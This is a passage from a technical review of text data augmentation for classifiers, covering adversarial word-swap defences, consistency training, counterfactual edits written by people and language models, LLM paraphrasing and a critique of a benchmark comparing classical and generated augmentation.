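Xu and colleagues emphasise gains of 14.6 and 13.9 points, but these are for sentences in the training set. The gains were about 40% smaller on test sentences, and random replacement alone achieved more than half of these smaller gains. The search helped far more against the attack itself, although the attack still succeeded on 34% to 73% of sentences. Accuracy on unaltered test data never fell by more than 1.3 points.

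A higher ρ is not always better, because every flip lowers it, even when the new word changes the true label, as when "dull" replaces "superb". The defended classifiers reached a ρ of 99.8% on film reviews from the training set, which suggests that they had stopped reacting to single words even when they should. Testing this requires edits meant to change the label.

Yousefi Jordehi, Mirroshandel and Rambow (2026), in *Label-Aware Pseudo-Training Sample Generation for Text Classification*, run the search in the opposite direction, to make the correct label more likely. They insert K extra tokens at random positions in a training sentence and feed it to a T5 model whose parameters stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the embeddings p of the inserted tokens, with the update p ← p − η∇L, where η is the step size and L is the loss on the correct label. The adjusted embeddings are never converted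 back into words, so the new training example exists only as a list of vectors.

Augmenting with vectors instead of new text avoids the cost of generating text and the risk that its meaning drifts. To support the point about cost, Yousefi Jordehi and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Cegin and colleagues, in which older editing methods often matched or beat paraphrases from language models when there were enough human examples. The vector method improved substantially on training without augmentation across several classification benchmarks. However, it ensures only that T5 gives the label a higher probability, and nobody can read the vectors to check their meaning. It also makes each example easier for T5, whereas the data maps of Swayamdipta and colleagues showed that ambiguous examples helped transfer most.

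### Synthetic noise and real edits

Programs that scramble letters or swap words change text differently from how people do. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested whether training on artificial noise prepares a model for real changes. They replaced the passages in question-answering datasets with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, and kept only questions where the dataset's answer still appeared in the edited passage.

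These edits did little harm on the full test sets. Among 16 models fine-tuned on SQuAD, F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, fell by at most about 3%. Wu and colleagues therefore built two harder sets, of 234 and 442 questions, from questions that at least one of these models had answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it.

They then retrained six of the models on the original data plus real edits to the training passages. On the smaller set, the F1 of DeBERTa-large rose from 78.5 to 81.5 on edited passages but fell from 92.5 to 91.8 on the originals. The F1 of RoBERTa-large fell on both, from 79.5 to 76.5 on edited passages and from 90.2 to 87.2 on the originals. On the larger set, all six models improved on edited passages and five got worse on the originals.

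Separate training runs used 13 kinds of synthetic noise instead, each at a rate of 30%. Five changed characters, for example by imitating scanning errors, and eight changed words, for example by deleting them or replacing them with synonyms or substitutes from RoBERTa. This training also helped with the real edits, in some cases more than training on real edits did, although a clear gap between edited and original passages remained. DistilBERT, the weakest model, gained most, and larger models gained less. In machine translation, by contrast, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) found no such benefit from training on synthetic noise.

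Part of the improvement may come from how the team built the harder sets. They chose questions that the existing models happened to answer correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it. Retraining a model with only a new random seed would probably also raise its score on the edited passages and lower it on the originals. Such a control run would separate this selection effect from real improvement.

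Some of the apparent failures were also not real failures. Human annotators could still find the correct answer in 86% of a sample of 210 edited passages that had misled a model. In one case, a vandal appears to have changed "World War II" to "World War I" in a passage about urban sprawl in Jacksonville. The question asked what the city suffered from after World War I, which the original passage did not answer. Two models answered "rapid urban sprawl", which was correct according to the edited passage but was scored as an error.

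### Consistency training

Augmentation treats an altered copy as one more example with its own label. Consistency training also links the copy to its original, by penalising the model when its outputs for the two differ. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used it to fine-tune models for voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent, "set alarm", and pick out the details, or slots, such as the time. The training loss is

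L = λ₁L_C + λ₂L_P + λ₃L_JS.

L_C is the ordinary loss on the clean request, L_P is the same loss on the altered one, and the weights λ set how much each term counts. L_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), averaged over output tokens, where p and q are the model's next-token probabilities given the clean and altered requests and m is their mean. Training without L_JS is plain augmentation.

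Suppose the model chooses between two intents and gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for the clean request and 0.6 for the altered one. Both answers are right, but the divergence is 0.06, so training pushes the two probabilities together. If both probabilities were 0.2, the divergence would be zero even though both answers were wrong, so the loss keeps the two ordinary terms.

Qiang and colleagues altered requests with sound-alike words, synonyms and paraphrases. On average, consistency training recovered 59% of the accuracy lost on intents and 69% of the F1 lost on slots. It also beat plain augmentation while using a tenth as many altered examples, so pairing each altered request with its original seems to teach the model something that extra examples alone do not. But the tests used the same three kinds of change as the training, so they give little evidence about noise that the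 engineers did not foresee. Consistency training also depends on edits that preserve meaning. If an edit deletes "not", the penalty for inconsistent predictions teaches the model to ignore negation.

Averaging over a long output can also hide a serious error. The divergence at one token cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), so in a 100-token summary, a completely different number at one token adds at most 0.007 to L_JS. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, therefore split the clean and altered outputs into segments, match them up and penalise the segments whose meaning has changed most. They also limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pre-trained state. On summarisation tasks, this made models more robust to typos, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases, and they transferred better to other summarisation data sets than models trained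 with whole-output consistency.

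## Editing a phrase so that the label changes

Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on pairs of texts that are almost identical but have different labels. Its edits change the correct label, unlike those used in training on noise, which keep it.

### How a flipped copy removes a shortcut

The procedure has four steps, shown here on the invented festival review with the label "positive":

1. Choose the phrase that decides the label, "superb and kept me watching to the end".
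2. Ask the generator to change that phrase so that the opposite label fits, and to leave the rest alone. The second sentence becomes "The plot is thin, but the two leads are worse and I left before the end."
3. Check the new label, by having a person or a separate classifier read the edited text without the original.
4. Train on both versions, each with its own label.

"I saw this at a festival" now appears once under each label, so it no longer helps to predict the label. The same arithmetic removes much stronger shortcuts. Suppose "horror" appears in 90 of 100 negative reviews and 10 of 100 positive ones, and the generator writes a flipped copy of every review without touching that word:

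| Reviews with "horror" | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Flipped copies | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

A classifier that looked only for "horror" would score 90% on the originals and 50% on the combined set. Each original and its edited version have opposite labels, so any word that the edits leave alone ends up equally common under both labels. Nobody has to know in advance that "horror" is a shortcut.

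Before language models could write such copies, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write them for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. For $0.65 per text, workers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes. "Horror" and "romantic" were among the words a simple linear classifier relied on most, but both lost their influence when it was trained on the originals and revisions together.

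They also trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half revised. The mixed set raised accuracy on revised reviews from 86.1% to 95.1% and lowered it on original ones from 90.2% to 88.5%. Accuracy on text from other sources also rose, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

### What happens to phrases that the editor leaves alone

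The classifier learns to ignore "horror" because the word appears under both labels, but the same happens to unchanged phrases that should affect its prediction. If the generator had changed only "superb" to "dull", then "kept me watching to the end" would also appear under both labels, and the classifier would learn to ignore it.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference, where each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is entailment, contradiction or, if neither applies, neutral. The premise mentions a lady's two children eating a pizza. An editor turns the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". From this pair, a classifier that counts words learns that the verb matters and "two" does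 not, so it will miss the contradiction when a hypothesis says "three children" instead.

They worked out the general case for a linear model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each feature equal yμ plus random noise, where μ is the strength of the feature's link to the label. Regression on the originals gives weight to every linked feature, real or spurious. An edited copy gets the opposite label, and its chosen features shift by −2yμ to match. For these features, the average product of feature and label is still μ. For an unedited feature, it is μ in the originals and −μ in the copies, which averages to zero, so regression on both ignores that feature. This is ideal if the edits change every real feature, but harmful if they miss important ones.

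Adding edited examples can do harm when the edits reach too small a share, m, of the real features' squared strength. Joshi and He assume noise of variance 1 and total squared strengths of 1 for the real features and 1 for the spurious ones. They measure a model's error as its squared distance from a model that uses only the real features, on data where the spurious features no longer predict the label. They state that augmentation does worse than no augmentation when m is below about 0.77. Working through the same assumptions gives an error of 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with it, so the two are equal at m = 0.5. By either threshold, edits that reach a third of the real features' squared strength do harm.

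Human edits cluster in a few types. Joshi and He sorted the revisions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected for SNLI, a large set of premise–hypothesis pairs. About 84% inserted words, swapped single words or replaced short phrases, while 5% changed a number or quantity and 3% a negation. Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind. Compared with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs, the model trained on insertions was more accurate on new insertions (79.3% against 74.9%) but less accurate on quantity edits (66.3% against 74.4%) and negation edits (55.0% against 69.3%). Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, transferred better, with accuracy never more than about 3 points below that from ordinary data.

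Joshi and He found that, with the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, adding more kinds of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a similar data set drawn from more kinds of writing. However, edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Stronger pre-training also reduced the benefit. Training on the human-edited set instead of ordinary pairs raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

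Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found something similar. Edited pairs improved transfer, but no more than the same number of ordinary pairs did, and the improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences. They concluded that paying people for edits makes little sense if a new example takes as long to write. This objection is weaker when a generator writes the edits in seconds.

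The balancing argument applies only to words that editors leave unchanged, and the words they insert can become new shortcuts. "No" was among the words that the SNLI editors most often inserted to turn entailment into contradiction, and negation was associated with contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in SNLI. Joshi and He tested their classifiers on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edits. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, which is the shortcut that the HANS test set tests for.

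### SALAD

If each edit reaches only some of the phrases that matter, a training method can try to get more from each pair. In April 2025, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, combined edits from a language model with a loss that compares each text with two altered versions of itself. They build the versions as follows:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the original texts. For each part of speech, such as verbs, delete all its words from the texts and measure how far accuracy falls.
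2. Call a part of speech causal if the fall exceeds a threshold, which the main text gives as 0.1 and an appendix as 1%. For film reviews, the causal ones were verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs.
3. Make a "positive" version by replacing k random words from the other parts of speech, such as "the" and "for", with a placeholder for an unknown word. The choice of words changes in every epoch, and k is 8 for film reviews and 1 for sexism detection and language inference.
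4. Make a "negative" version by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to flip the label by changing a few causal words and otherwise preserve the text.

Let d⁺ be the distance between the classifier's internal representations of the original and the positive version, and d⁻ the distance to the negative version. The contrastive loss uses their averages over a batch:

L_CL = max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + α)

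With d⁺ = 0.2, d⁻ = 0.5 and a margin α of 1, the contrastive loss L_CL is 0.7. It is zero only when the flipped text is at least 1 further away than the masked text. The full loss is (1 − λ)L_CE + λL_CL, where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. The weight λ was 0.9 for film reviews and language inference and 0.3 for sexism detection.

Step 2 identifies the features a classifier uses, whether or not they determine the label, so "causal" overstates their role. Bae and colleagues motivate their method with a classifier that treats the name "Spielberg" as praise. If a classifier has learned that shortcut, deleting nouns lowers its accuracy, so the method classifies nouns as causal and never masks "Spielberg".

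The next table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after training with EDA's random word edits, human counterfactual edits or SALAD. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test set | Ordinary | EDA | Human edits | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Film reviews, human-edited | 92.3 | 93.7 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Yelp | 94.9 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
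| SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) | 79.4 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Food reviews | 95.2 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| Twitter posts | 73.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| Sexism | 92.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sexism, human-edited | 49.2 | 37.7 | 91.8 | 88.5 |
| Sexism, other source | 81.0 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| SNLI | 87.5 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| SNLI, human-edited | 69.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| MNLI, hard, matched | 73.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
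| MNLI, hard, mismatched | 74.0 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 74.9 |

SALAD's largest gains in transfer were on SST-2 and Twitter posts, but EDA, which edits words at random, achieved about three-quarters of the gain on SST-2 and two-thirds of the gain on Twitter posts. On MNLI, SALAD gained about 1 point. Flipped examples mattered most on the sexism test in which crowd workers had edited sexist texts to make them harmless. Classifiers trained with ordinary fine-tuning got about half of these texts right, and those trained with EDA only 38%, which suggests that they were reacting to the topic of a text and not to its claim.

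Some of the transfer scores may also be slightly too high, because Bae and colleagues chose k = 8 after seeing that it worked especially well on out-of-distribution data.

The contrastive loss seems to matter more than the edits alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on the language inference data gave an average accuracy of 73.6% on the two MNLI sets. Adding GPT's edits to the data lowered this to 68.8%, and adding human edits lowered it to 71.6%. The full method reached 74.5%. Replacing its masked versions with EDA's gave 73.8%, and replacing them with paraphrases from a language model gave 72.5%, so most of the recovery did not depend on the parts of speech. Consistency training had a similar advantage over plain augmentation.

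### Contrast sets for SNLI

Engineers can use the same edits to test models. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets. People who know a data set well make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the correct label changes, and check whether the model still answers correctly. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) cites an average of three minutes per example for human annotators and reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 examples in 90 minutes.

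Lin took 1,500 SNLI test pairs, 500 with each of the three labels, and had Gemini rewrite each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other labels. Lin then trained ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from Google, on SNLI's 550,000 training pairs plus these 3,000 examples, which made up about 0.5% of the training data.

| Test set | SNLI only | SNLI plus contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI test | 89.0 | 89.1 |
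| Contrast set used in training | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| New contrast set | 85.0 | 87.9 |

The 7.4-point gain in the middle row mostly shows that the model had learned its training data. Only the last row tests generalisation to new edits. There, out of 3,000 answers, the added training turned 141 from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong, a difference too large to be chance. On the original test, the counts were 198 and 190, so the 0.1-point gain means little. The training data had also included rewrites of some of those test pairs.

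Gemini wrote the new set too, so the test does not show how the model would handle edits by people. The gains were also uneven. Errors fell from 25.8% to 18.8% when the edit changed the label from neutral to contradiction, and from 7.4% to 3.4% when it changed the label from entailment to contradiction. They fell by only 0.6 and 1.4 points when the original label was contradiction. Lin suspects that the model became slightly biased towards predicting contradiction. Wrong labels may account for some of the remaining errors, because Lin checked only a tenth of the training contrast set by hand.

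### Human edits against generated ones

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits from three models for training detectors of sexism and hate speech. The models were ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo), Flan-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write counterfactuals. The team assumed that every generated edit had flipped its label, as is necessary without human reviewers, and trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data. Both human and ChatGPT edits improved transfer to other data sets. Human edits did best on hate speech, and a mixture of human and generated edits did best on sexism. Training on edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice led to poor transfer.

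Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task, without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to flip the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. The failure rates across all three generators were 57% and 70%, which implies averages of about 79% and 84% for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. Edits made up half of the hate speech training set, so ChatGPT's failures would have mislabelled about a fifth of it. Its edits still improved transfer, which suggests that the benefit of reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts can outweigh the harm from a good deal of label noise. The comparison between human and generated edits somewhat favours the human ones, because earlier researchers had already removed those that were invalid.

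People also changed fewer tokens than ChatGPT did. For sexism, people changed 2.4 tokens on average, Flan-T5 2.6 and ChatGPT 11.6. For hate speech, people changed 6.7, Flan-T5 2.6 and ChatGPT 14.5. Flan-T5's edits to the sexist texts were about as small as the human ones, but it often changed the wrong word. For example, it turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "less willing", which is the same kind of generalisation. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were also easier for the classifier to learn than human ones. Sen and colleagues think this may explain their weaker transfer, which fits the finding from data maps that ambiguous examples help most.

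Later work has tried to raise the success rate by letting the generator revise failed edits. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a BERT classifier checks each edit. If it does not predict the target label, the generator revises the edit using feedback such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success because further revision sometimes undid the flip. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) asked seven open models to edit a text so that their own answer would change to a given target, then gave each model its edited text as a new problem.

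The next table compares the results. The generator is ChatGPT in the first two rows and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in the others. Similarity is a score for shared meaning, with 1 for identical texts, and edit distance is given as a percentage of the longer text's length.

| Study | Task | Judge of the flip | Success | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | Sexism | People | 86% | 11.6 tokens |
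| Sen and colleagues | Hate speech | People | 58% | 14.5 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Film reviews | BERT | 92%; 99.6% with critiques | Similarity 0.87; 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | News topics | BERT | 42%; 90% with critiques | Similarity 0.71; 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues | SNLI hypotheses | BERT | 53%; 68% with critiques | Similarity 0.93; 0.86 |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | SST-2 | The generator | 94% | Edit distance 42% |
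| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Language inference | The generator | 87% | Edit distance 38% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | School mathematics | The generator | 13% | Edit distance 5% |

Sentiment is easy to reverse because it depends on a few adjectives. Changing the topic of a news item requires a much larger rewrite, and changing the answer to a mathematics problem requires exact calculation. In one test, a Llama model had to alter a word problem so that the answer became 25. It wrote a problem whose correct answer was 22, then calculated the answer as 26. The generators in the table are all weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably fail less often, especially at mathematics.

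The measured success rate depends on the judge as well as the generator. Llama 3.3's success rate in mathematics rose from 13% to 61% when its original answer and the instruction to reach a new one were still in its context, and that of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 0% to 86%. An engineer who uses the generator to check its own edits should therefore start a new conversation for each check. BERT is also an imperfect judge, because an edit that changes its prediction may exploit a weakness in the model, like the single-word swaps of Xu and colleagues, without changing the correct label.

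A better test is to train on the edits, as Wang and colleagues did with edits generated by OLMo 2 7B. For film reviews, models trained only on the original data scored 77.9% on the ordinary test set and 50.1% on human-edited reviews. Adding human edits to the training data raised these scores to 92.7% and 91.3%, and adding the best generated edits raised them to 93.1% and 90.1%. Flip rates predicted these scores poorly. Edits made with written critiques flipped BERT's prediction 98.4% of the time, but training on them gave only 72.0% on human-edited reviews. Edits guided by SHAP, which scores each word's influence on the prediction, flipped it 96.8% of the time and gave 90.3%.

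On SNLI, classifiers trained with human edits to the hypothesis scored 58.4% on the ordinary test and 57.0% on human-edited pairs, while those trained with the best generated edits scored 44.1% and 36.9%. Human edits led by about 14 and 20 points, although Wang and colleagues call the advantage marginal. The size of the gap may not carry over to better-trained models, because all the SNLI classifiers were weak. The one trained without any edits scored 40.9%, and guessing gives 33%.

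Edits larger than the human ones can also be useful. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites that change more of the sentence. When added to film reviews, these rewrites beat the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues on most out-of-distribution sentiment tests, though the human edits did better on human-edited test sets, which they resemble. This fits the linear model, since a larger edit changes more of the phrases that matter.

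Looser rewriting can also produce text that doesn't match its intended label. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieves related text and has GPT-3 use it when writing the new version. In the comparison by Bae and colleagues, training with these rewrites gave the best score of any method on Twitter posts, 86.8%, but cut accuracy on SNLI from 87.5% to 64.7%. Bae and colleagues print an example in which the original is a negative review by someone glad to see the closing credits. CORE's version, which should have been positive, includes the words "I hate this movie so much".

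## Paraphrasing sentences and writing new examples

When an LLM paraphrases a whole sentence or writes a new one, it adds far more new wording to the training data than a word swap can. These methods are meant to train the model on more of the ways people express the same thing. The engineer copies the original label or chooses one in advance, so unlike counterfactual edits, the methods are not designed to stop the model from relying on shortcuts.

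### What stays fixed and how the label fails

| Procedure | What the generator receives | What stays fixed | How the label fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A human review | Its meaning, and so its label | The rewrite weakens or drops the verdict |
| New example from a label | "Write a positive film review" | The label | The text fits another label better |
| New example from an error | A review that the trained model got wrong | The kind of difficulty | The human label was wrong, and the new texts copy the mistake |
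| New example for a sparse region | Reviews from a thinly covered group | The label and style of the group | The text drifts into a neighbouring label |

*AugGPT* (2023) uses ChatGPT to rephrase every training sentence several times and gives each version the label of its source. With only a few training examples, this gave higher test accuracy than earlier augmentation methods. Paraphrasing an ordinary sentence rarely makes its label wrong. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) checked by hand a tenth of the texts they had generated for sentiment, news and intent classification. All the language model paraphrases they checked were valid, compared with 95–97% of the texts with inserted or swapped words.

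Specialised text is harder to paraphrase safely. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, asked a three-billion-parameter Llama model to rephrase hospital notes without changing the medical information. The model dropped 49% of the medical keywords and added unfounded ones equal to 59% of the original number. Some of these changes were harmless synonyms, but when the team matched medical concepts instead of words, 44% of the concepts were still missing.

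One of Cho and colleagues' tasks was to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The label comes from hospital records, so rewriting a patient's note cannot make it false, but can remove the evidence for it. The researchers had a small medical model list the critical terms in each note and told the generator to keep them. If the small model finds a share r of these terms, and the generator alters a listed term with probability ε and an unlisted one with probability p, the expected share of altered terms is at most rε + (1 − r)p. With r = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.49, this bound is about 18%, compared with 49% without the list. In practice, the generator kept 79% of the keywords with the list and 51% without it.

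BERT's accuracy on the readmission task was 72.1% without augmentation, 73.6% with the plain paraphrases and 75.7% with the guided ones. The faulty paraphrases also helped BERT on the other two tasks, predicting death in hospital and length of stay. When Qwen-3 was trained instead, they slightly lowered accuracy on readmission and death in hospital, though by less than the variation between runs. Losing facts from a text evidently does less damage than giving it a wrong label.

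*ZeroShotDataAug* (2023) took the second route in the table and gave ChatGPT a description of the task but no example texts. This beat the most popular augmentation methods of the time on three data sets with little training data. The label may not fit the generated text, as with any text written without a source. For example, a generator asked for a neutral review may write a mildly favourable one.

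*LLM2LLM* (2024) concentrates on what the trained model has not yet learned:

1. Fine-tune the model on the small human set.
2. Collect the training examples that it still gets wrong.
3. Have a stronger model write new examples resembling those.
4. Add the new examples to the training set and repeat.

The loop depends on correct human labels. Data maps showed that many of the examples a classifier cannot learn are mislabelled, and a generator that imitates such an example will probably repeat the annotator's mistake.

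Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CIEGAD*, look for parts of the human data with few examples. They give each class a share of the new texts in inverse proportion to its size. If 900 reviews are positive, 90 are negative and 10 are mixed, and the engineer wants 1,000 new ones, the targets are 10 positive, 99 negative and 891 mixed reviews.

The program groups the texts in each class by their embeddings and assigns more of the new texts to small, isolated or sparse clusters. For each cluster, the generator receives a written profile and 20 real texts at a time. It writes ten sentences to fill gaps inside the cluster and ten to extend it outwards. Filters remove near-duplicates and texts whose embeddings lie in the wrong direction, and a second language model grades the rest on five criteria, including emotion and style.

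The filter for gap-filling texts is described as accepting points between an inner group of examples, with centre c₁, and an outer group, with centre c₂. But its formula, (x − c₁)·(c₂ − c₁) ≤ 0, accepts points on the side of c₁ away from c₂.

This allocation could create a new shortcut. In the example, 99% of the mixed reviews are synthetic, compared with about 1% of the positive ones, so a classifier could learn to treat the generator's style as a sign of a mixed review.

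### Eleven methods on seven data sets

Inoshita compared these procedures with much cheaper ones. Each of the seven training sets had 5,000 human examples, and each method added about 5,000 more. Inoshita trained DistilBERT for three epochs on every combination of training set and method, using five random seeds for each.

The four classical methods were EDA, which makes random word edits; AEDA, which inserts punctuation; translation into German and back; and EmbSMOTE. EmbSMOTE picks a point between two neighbouring examples of the same class in embedding space, then returns the real training text nearest to that point. It therefore adds only repeats of human examples with their original labels.

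Llama 3.1 8B generated the text for six methods:

- a plain paraphrase
- a new example for a given label
- a method under the name AugGPT
- CoTAM, in which the generator first reasons about what signals the class
- LLM2LLM
- CIEGAD

The eleventh method, Inoshita's own VoidGen, finds gaps in embedding space and feeds their coordinates to the generator as vectors. It scored highest on TREC, at 0.964, but crashed on four of the five seeds on the dataset with 28 emotions.

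The original AugGPT paraphrases sentences, but Inoshita's version shows the generator a few examples of a class and asks for another. The label-conditioned method is supposed to work without examples, but its printed prompt contains three, so the benchmark does not test writing from a label alone.

The next table gives macro F1. Imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

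| Data set | Classes | Imbalance | No augmentation | Four classical methods | Six language-model baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 1.1 | 0.910 | 0.910–0.913 | 0.904–0.911 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 1.2 | 0.990 | 0.989–0.991 | 0.988–0.991 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 1.3 | 0.874 | 0.871–0.877 | 0.868–0.879 |
| Emo (emotions) | 6 | 9.5 | 0.801 | 0.850–0.869 | 0.815–0.832 |
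| GoEmotions-13 (emotions) | 13 | 15.6 | 0.460 | 0.590–0.597 | 0.521–0.560 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 15.9 | 0.903 | 0.954–0.961 | 0.931–0.955 |
| GoEmotions-28 (emotions) | 28 | 527.7 | 0.182 | 0.277–0.292 | 0.203–0.257 |

On the three balanced sets, augmentation made little difference, whichever method was used. On the four imbalanced sets, every method did better than no augmentation, and the classical methods beat nearly all of the language-model baselines. The difference between adding punctuation and EmbSMOTE was not statistically significant on any of the seven sets.

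In GoEmotions-28, the classical methods gained their lead on emotion classes with 20 to 250 training examples. Classes with at least 250 examples reached an F1 of 0.62 to 0.90 with every method. Six rare classes, including grief and relief, scored zero with all the classical methods. CIEGAD and VoidGen occasionally scored between 0.07 and 0.33 on one of them, but raising one class in 28 from 0 to 0.33 adds only 0.012 to macro F1.

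### Class structure, length and vocabulary

Inoshita argues that augmentation works when the new texts keep each class in the same region of embedding space. EmbSMOTE does this by construction because it returns real examples. In plots of the embeddings, CIEGAD's texts form dense clumps at the edges of the human data, and the label-conditioned texts form one or two clumps outside it. Under this explanation, texts that fall outside their class's region act as label noise.

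Label-conditioned texts were two to four times as long as the human ones. The paraphrase, AugGPT and CoTAM texts were longer than the originals on datasets of short texts and shorter on datasets of long ones. Across the methods, macro F1 correlated negatively with average text length (r = −0.34) and positively with breadth of vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words (r = 0.51).

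This evidence is weaker than the paper's title, *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, suggests. Inoshita computed five properties of the added texts: uniqueness, vocabulary, two measures of length, and label balance. None of them measures class structure, so the central claim rests on the plots and on how EmbSMOTE works. Nobody checked the generated labels by hand. Cegin and colleagues found no invalid paraphrases from their generators, one of which was the same size as Inoshita's, but their label sets were simpler than 28 emotions.

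Length and vocabulary are also hard to separate, because longer texts repeat more words and so score lower on vocabulary diversity, even if the generator's vocabulary is just as large.

Some of the printed prompts also suit only emotion data. The label-conditioned template asks for text that expresses "the emotion" named by the label. If the same template was used for all seven datasets, the generator had to write texts expressing the emotion "sports" or "location". That could explain why this method did significantly worse than EmbSMOTE on news topics and question types.

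### Testing the benchmark's conclusions

Methods based on a language model significantly outperformed EmbSMOTE in two of the paper's 42 comparisons, although the abstract describes them all as statistically equivalent or inferior. The plain paraphrase won on SST-2 (0.879 against 0.872) and CoTAM won on DBpedia (0.991 against 0.989). Both margins are tiny, and without a correction for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such win. The losses on the emotion sets are too large for chance to explain.

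The 0.063 gap that the abstract reports on GoEmotions-28 is EmbSMOTE's lead over CIEGAD. EmbSMOTE's lead over the best language-model baseline is 0.035. The abstract also describes the gap as widening steadily with imbalance, but CIEGAD's deficit is 0.076 on GoEmotions-13 and 0.003 on TREC, which have almost the same imbalance.

The comparison with no augmentation has a different problem. Every run lasted three epochs, but the augmented sets were twice as large, so with 32 examples per batch the unaugmented classifier trained for about 470 steps and the others for about 940. The extra training probably explains some of the jump from 0.182 to 0.292, especially since EmbSMOTE achieved it without adding any new sentences. Training on the original 5,000 examples for six epochs would show how much.

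All the augmented runs had the same number of steps, so this does not directly explain why classical methods beat generated text, though it may still favour them. Repeating real examples amounts to extra passes over the human data, which are most useful to a classifier that has not finished learning from it. With longer training, repeats would help less.

Inoshita argues that the weakness comes from generating text and then filtering it, rather than from the generator. To test this, Inoshita ran CIEGAD with Qwen3 8B, a newer model of the same size. Its score on GoEmotions-28 rose from 0.229 to 0.281, which was no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE. On GoEmotions-13 it rose from 0.521 to 0.545 but stayed well behind. Changing the generator thus removed about four-fifths of the gap on GoEmotions-28, the hardest set, which suggests that generator quality matters a good deal. Both models are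 far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

The original CIEGAD experiments suggest the same. Inoshita and colleagues generated text with GPT-4.1-mini and reported that smaller open models had struggled to follow the instructions in preliminary tests. For BERT with 15,000 human examples, CIEGAD raised macro F1 on a set of 13 emotions from 0.433 to 0.560. A prompt that only asked for each text to be rewritten in the voice of an invented person reached 0.518. However, the rival methods all used language models, so the experiment cannot show whether repeating real examples would have done as well.

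### When human examples are scarce

The case for generated text is strongest when each label has few human examples. Cegin and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa 267,300 times on six data sets, with 5 to 100 human examples per label and 1 to 15 new texts per example. They compared paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B with human sentences into which BERT had inserted extra words.

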